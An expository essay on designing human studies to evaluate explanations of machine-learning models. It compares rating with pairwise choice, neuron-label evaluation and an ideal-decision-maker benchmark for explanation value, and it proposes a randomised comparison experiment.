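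A person may also choose correctly without being able to explain the choice. They may feel that the gull goes with the terns but not know why, and a developer can't do much with that feeling. A stricter test would have one person write down what the unit responds to and a second person predict its activation on new photographs from the description alone. The description "white birds" would then fail on a tern on grass, if the test included one.

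But people can choose wrongly even when they have understood. As the protein trials illustrate, someone who has correctly identified the sea would fail to pick out an intruder that also showed a strip of sea.

### Rating one explanation or choosing between two

The form of the question matters even when researchers ask for opinions. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people either to rate explanations one at a time or to choose between two.

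The researchers trained classifiers to predict which customers would leave a phone company and which patients smoked. For each task, one classifier used the five most informative features, and the other used five informative features that an earlier survey had found easy to understand. In the smoking task, the second classifier used age and weight instead of two blood measurements, Gtp and serum creatinine. The classifiers were about equally accurate. Software then generated a short explanation of each prediction, listing the features that counted for and against it.

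In the first group, 59 people rated explanations of both kinds on a questionnaire with scores from 10 to 50. In the second, 60 people saw two explanations of the same prediction and picked the one they understood better.

| | Customers leaving | Smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Rating advantage of the understandable features | 1.03 points (p = .171) | 0.08 points (p = .851) |
| Times people chose the understandable features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |
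| Estimated chance that a typical person chooses them | 64.5% | 71.5% |

The ratings showed no significant difference, while the choices showed a clear one. Rossberg and colleagues point out that choosing is the more sensitive method and that nobody has validated their questionnaire. People also used the scale very differently. On the smoking task, nearly 80% of the variation in ratings came from some people giving consistently higher scores than others. But each person rated both kinds of explanation, so the analysis could remove this variation.

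The remaining difference between the ratings and the choices is hard to attribute to chance alone. Given how much each person's ratings varied, an advantage of 0.08 points corresponds to preferring the understandable features about 51% of the time, and the top of the margin of error corresponds to only about 58%. In the choice task, people picked them about 67% of the time. The two questions probably measured different things, since the questionnaire covered several aspects of quality, while the choice concerned only which explanation was easier to understand. Seeing two explanations side by side also makes it obvious that one uses "weight" where the other uses "Gtp".

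A large majority doesn't imply a large difference, though. If one explanation is very slightly easier to read and everyone notices, everyone will choose it. Both results also concern how well people felt they understood. Nobody had to predict the classifier's output or spot an error, and Rossberg and colleagues suggest measuring actual comprehension next. People can misjudge how well they understand. In HIVE, workers rated their own understanding lower after they saw how they had done on the task.

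La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, compared three methods of labelling what a unit responds to. They considered letting people rank the explanations but decided against it. Instead, they showed 100 people pictures with everything masked except the regions that activated a unit, together with one method's label. People rated how many of the label's concepts appeared in those regions, were at the right level of detail, and were relevant to the model's task.

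La Rosa and Gilpin showed labels one at a time mainly to be fair to the methods being compared. One method needs pictures in which people have already marked every object. The bird photographs had no such marks, so that method had to use a general collection of scenes. Its labels would nearly always have looked wrong next to labels made from bird photographs. Showing both collections of pictures would have been fairer, but La Rosa and Gilpin expected it to confuse people. Showing single labels also kept the survey the same for both models they studied.

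This decision had a cost. Another method included "bird" in every label for the bird model, even for units that responded only to heads or wings. Its labels still scored 3.22 out of 5 for level of detail, almost the same as the 3.27 for La Rosa and Gilpin's own method, which could name species, colours and parts. They suggest two explanations:

- "Bird" is true of every picture in the collection, so it is hard to fault, especially for someone who never sees a more specific label.
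- Many of these labels contained only the one concept, so people had to say that either all or none of the label was at the right level of detail, and they tended to be generous.

More people would probably have noticed that the label "bird" was too vague if it had appeared next to "bird's wing". La Rosa and Gilpin didn't test this, but it fits the evidence that people notice differences more easily when they can line up two similar things. The methods did differ in their ratings for relevance (2.59 and 4.30), so asking a more pointed question can also reveal a vague label without a comparison.

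### The most an explanation could add

A disappointing score can mean that people used an explanation badly or that there was little to gain from it. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose telling these apart by comparing people with an imaginary ideal decision-maker who knows exactly how the information in a case relates to the truth.

Let $s$ be the truth, $a$ the person's action and $u(a,s)$ the resulting score. Without looking at the case, the best average score is

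$$R_\varnothing = \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)].$$

After looking at the case $x$, the ideal decision-maker can choose the best action for each one:

$$R_X = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s) \mid x]\Big].$$

The difference, $R_X - R_\varnothing$, is the most that information about the case can be worth. Software computes an explanation from the case and the model's output, which the ideal decision-maker already has, so an explanation can only help real people get closer to $R_X$, not raise $R_X$ itself.

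Suppose the bird model labels 1,000 photographs, 800 sharp and 200 blurred, and anyone looking at a photograph can learn only whether it is sharp. The model is right on 768 of the sharp ones and 80 of the blurred ones. An inspector who accepts every label is right 848 times. The ideal inspector accepts the labels on sharp photographs, rejects those on blurred ones, and is right $768 + 120 = 888$ times. An explanation can therefore improve on accepting every label by at most four percentage points. If inspectors already reject the labels on blurred photographs without help, an explanation can add nothing.

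Guo and colleagues account for what people already know by calculating how well the ideal decision-maker would score using only people's unaided answers. The gap between that score and $R_X$ is the improvement left for an explanation to provide. They compare this gap with the actual effect, which is the difference between people's scores with and without the explanation in an experiment.

Real photographs are all different, so in a naive calculation the ideal inspector could memorise the answer to each one and score 100%. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, as the example does with sharpness, and checking that the score holds on new data. The result therefore depends on how the cases are grouped. People may also know things about a case that the data leave out. The limit is then too low unless researchers include people's own answers in the calculation.

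### What the re-analysis found

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments in which people classified text with a model's help. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Their unaided answers captured only about a fifth of what the ideal decision-maker could gain from the reviews. Heatmaps that highlighted influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing two nearest neighbours raised it by 8.

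Showing neighbours produced a gain of 8 points, but heatmaps that highlighted words at random produced a gain of 7, and the margins of error overlap. Random highlights contain no information about which reviews are fake, so most of the gain from neighbours may have come from something else, such as people following the model more often. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the neighbours themselves caused the gain.

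In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations contained almost no information beyond what people's own answers already reflected. A pilot without explanations could have predicted this failure and saved the cost of the full study.

They also analysed the decision whether to do a biopsy, using hospital data. Nearest neighbours with the same predicted label and with a different one contained more information about the disease than explanations from two common methods of weighting features. But the explanations contained much less information than the patients' records, and added little to the information in the doctors' decisions (inferred from their reports). This suggests that examples are relatively informative explanations, but that people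 would still have to study the case itself.

### Separating the answer from the information

The same benchmark helps explain why the existing tests don't show the value of comparison. Choosing among four predictions and judging one have different baselines and give people different information. Kim and colleagues changed both the display and the response between their tasks. In their bird studies, Nguyen and colleagues changed the examples on the screen but always asked for a yes or no. Rossberg and colleagues come closest to a direct test by randomly assigning people to rate or to choose, but they measured how well people felt they understood. None of these experiments randomly assigned people to compare cases or judge them one at a time, with the same information, and then counted how many of the classifier's errors each group caught.

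In such an experiment, everyone would see the same pairs of photographs, with the same labels and explanations. One group would say which label in each pair is more likely to be wrong. The other would score each label separately, from 0 to 100, for how likely it is to be wrong, and software would turn the scores into choices, much as Benton and Gallacher did with essay marks. Among the pairs with exactly one wrong label, researchers would then count how often each group's choices identified it.

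The second group would need to give scores because yes/no answers lose information, which would make comparison look better even if both groups saw the birds equally well. The pairs would also have to be random. If people knew that each pair contained exactly one wrong label, the group choosing between labels could use that fact on every pair, while the group scoring labels separately might not. Afterwards, both groups could predict the model's labels for new photographs, some shown singly and some in pairs, so that the test format favoured neither group.
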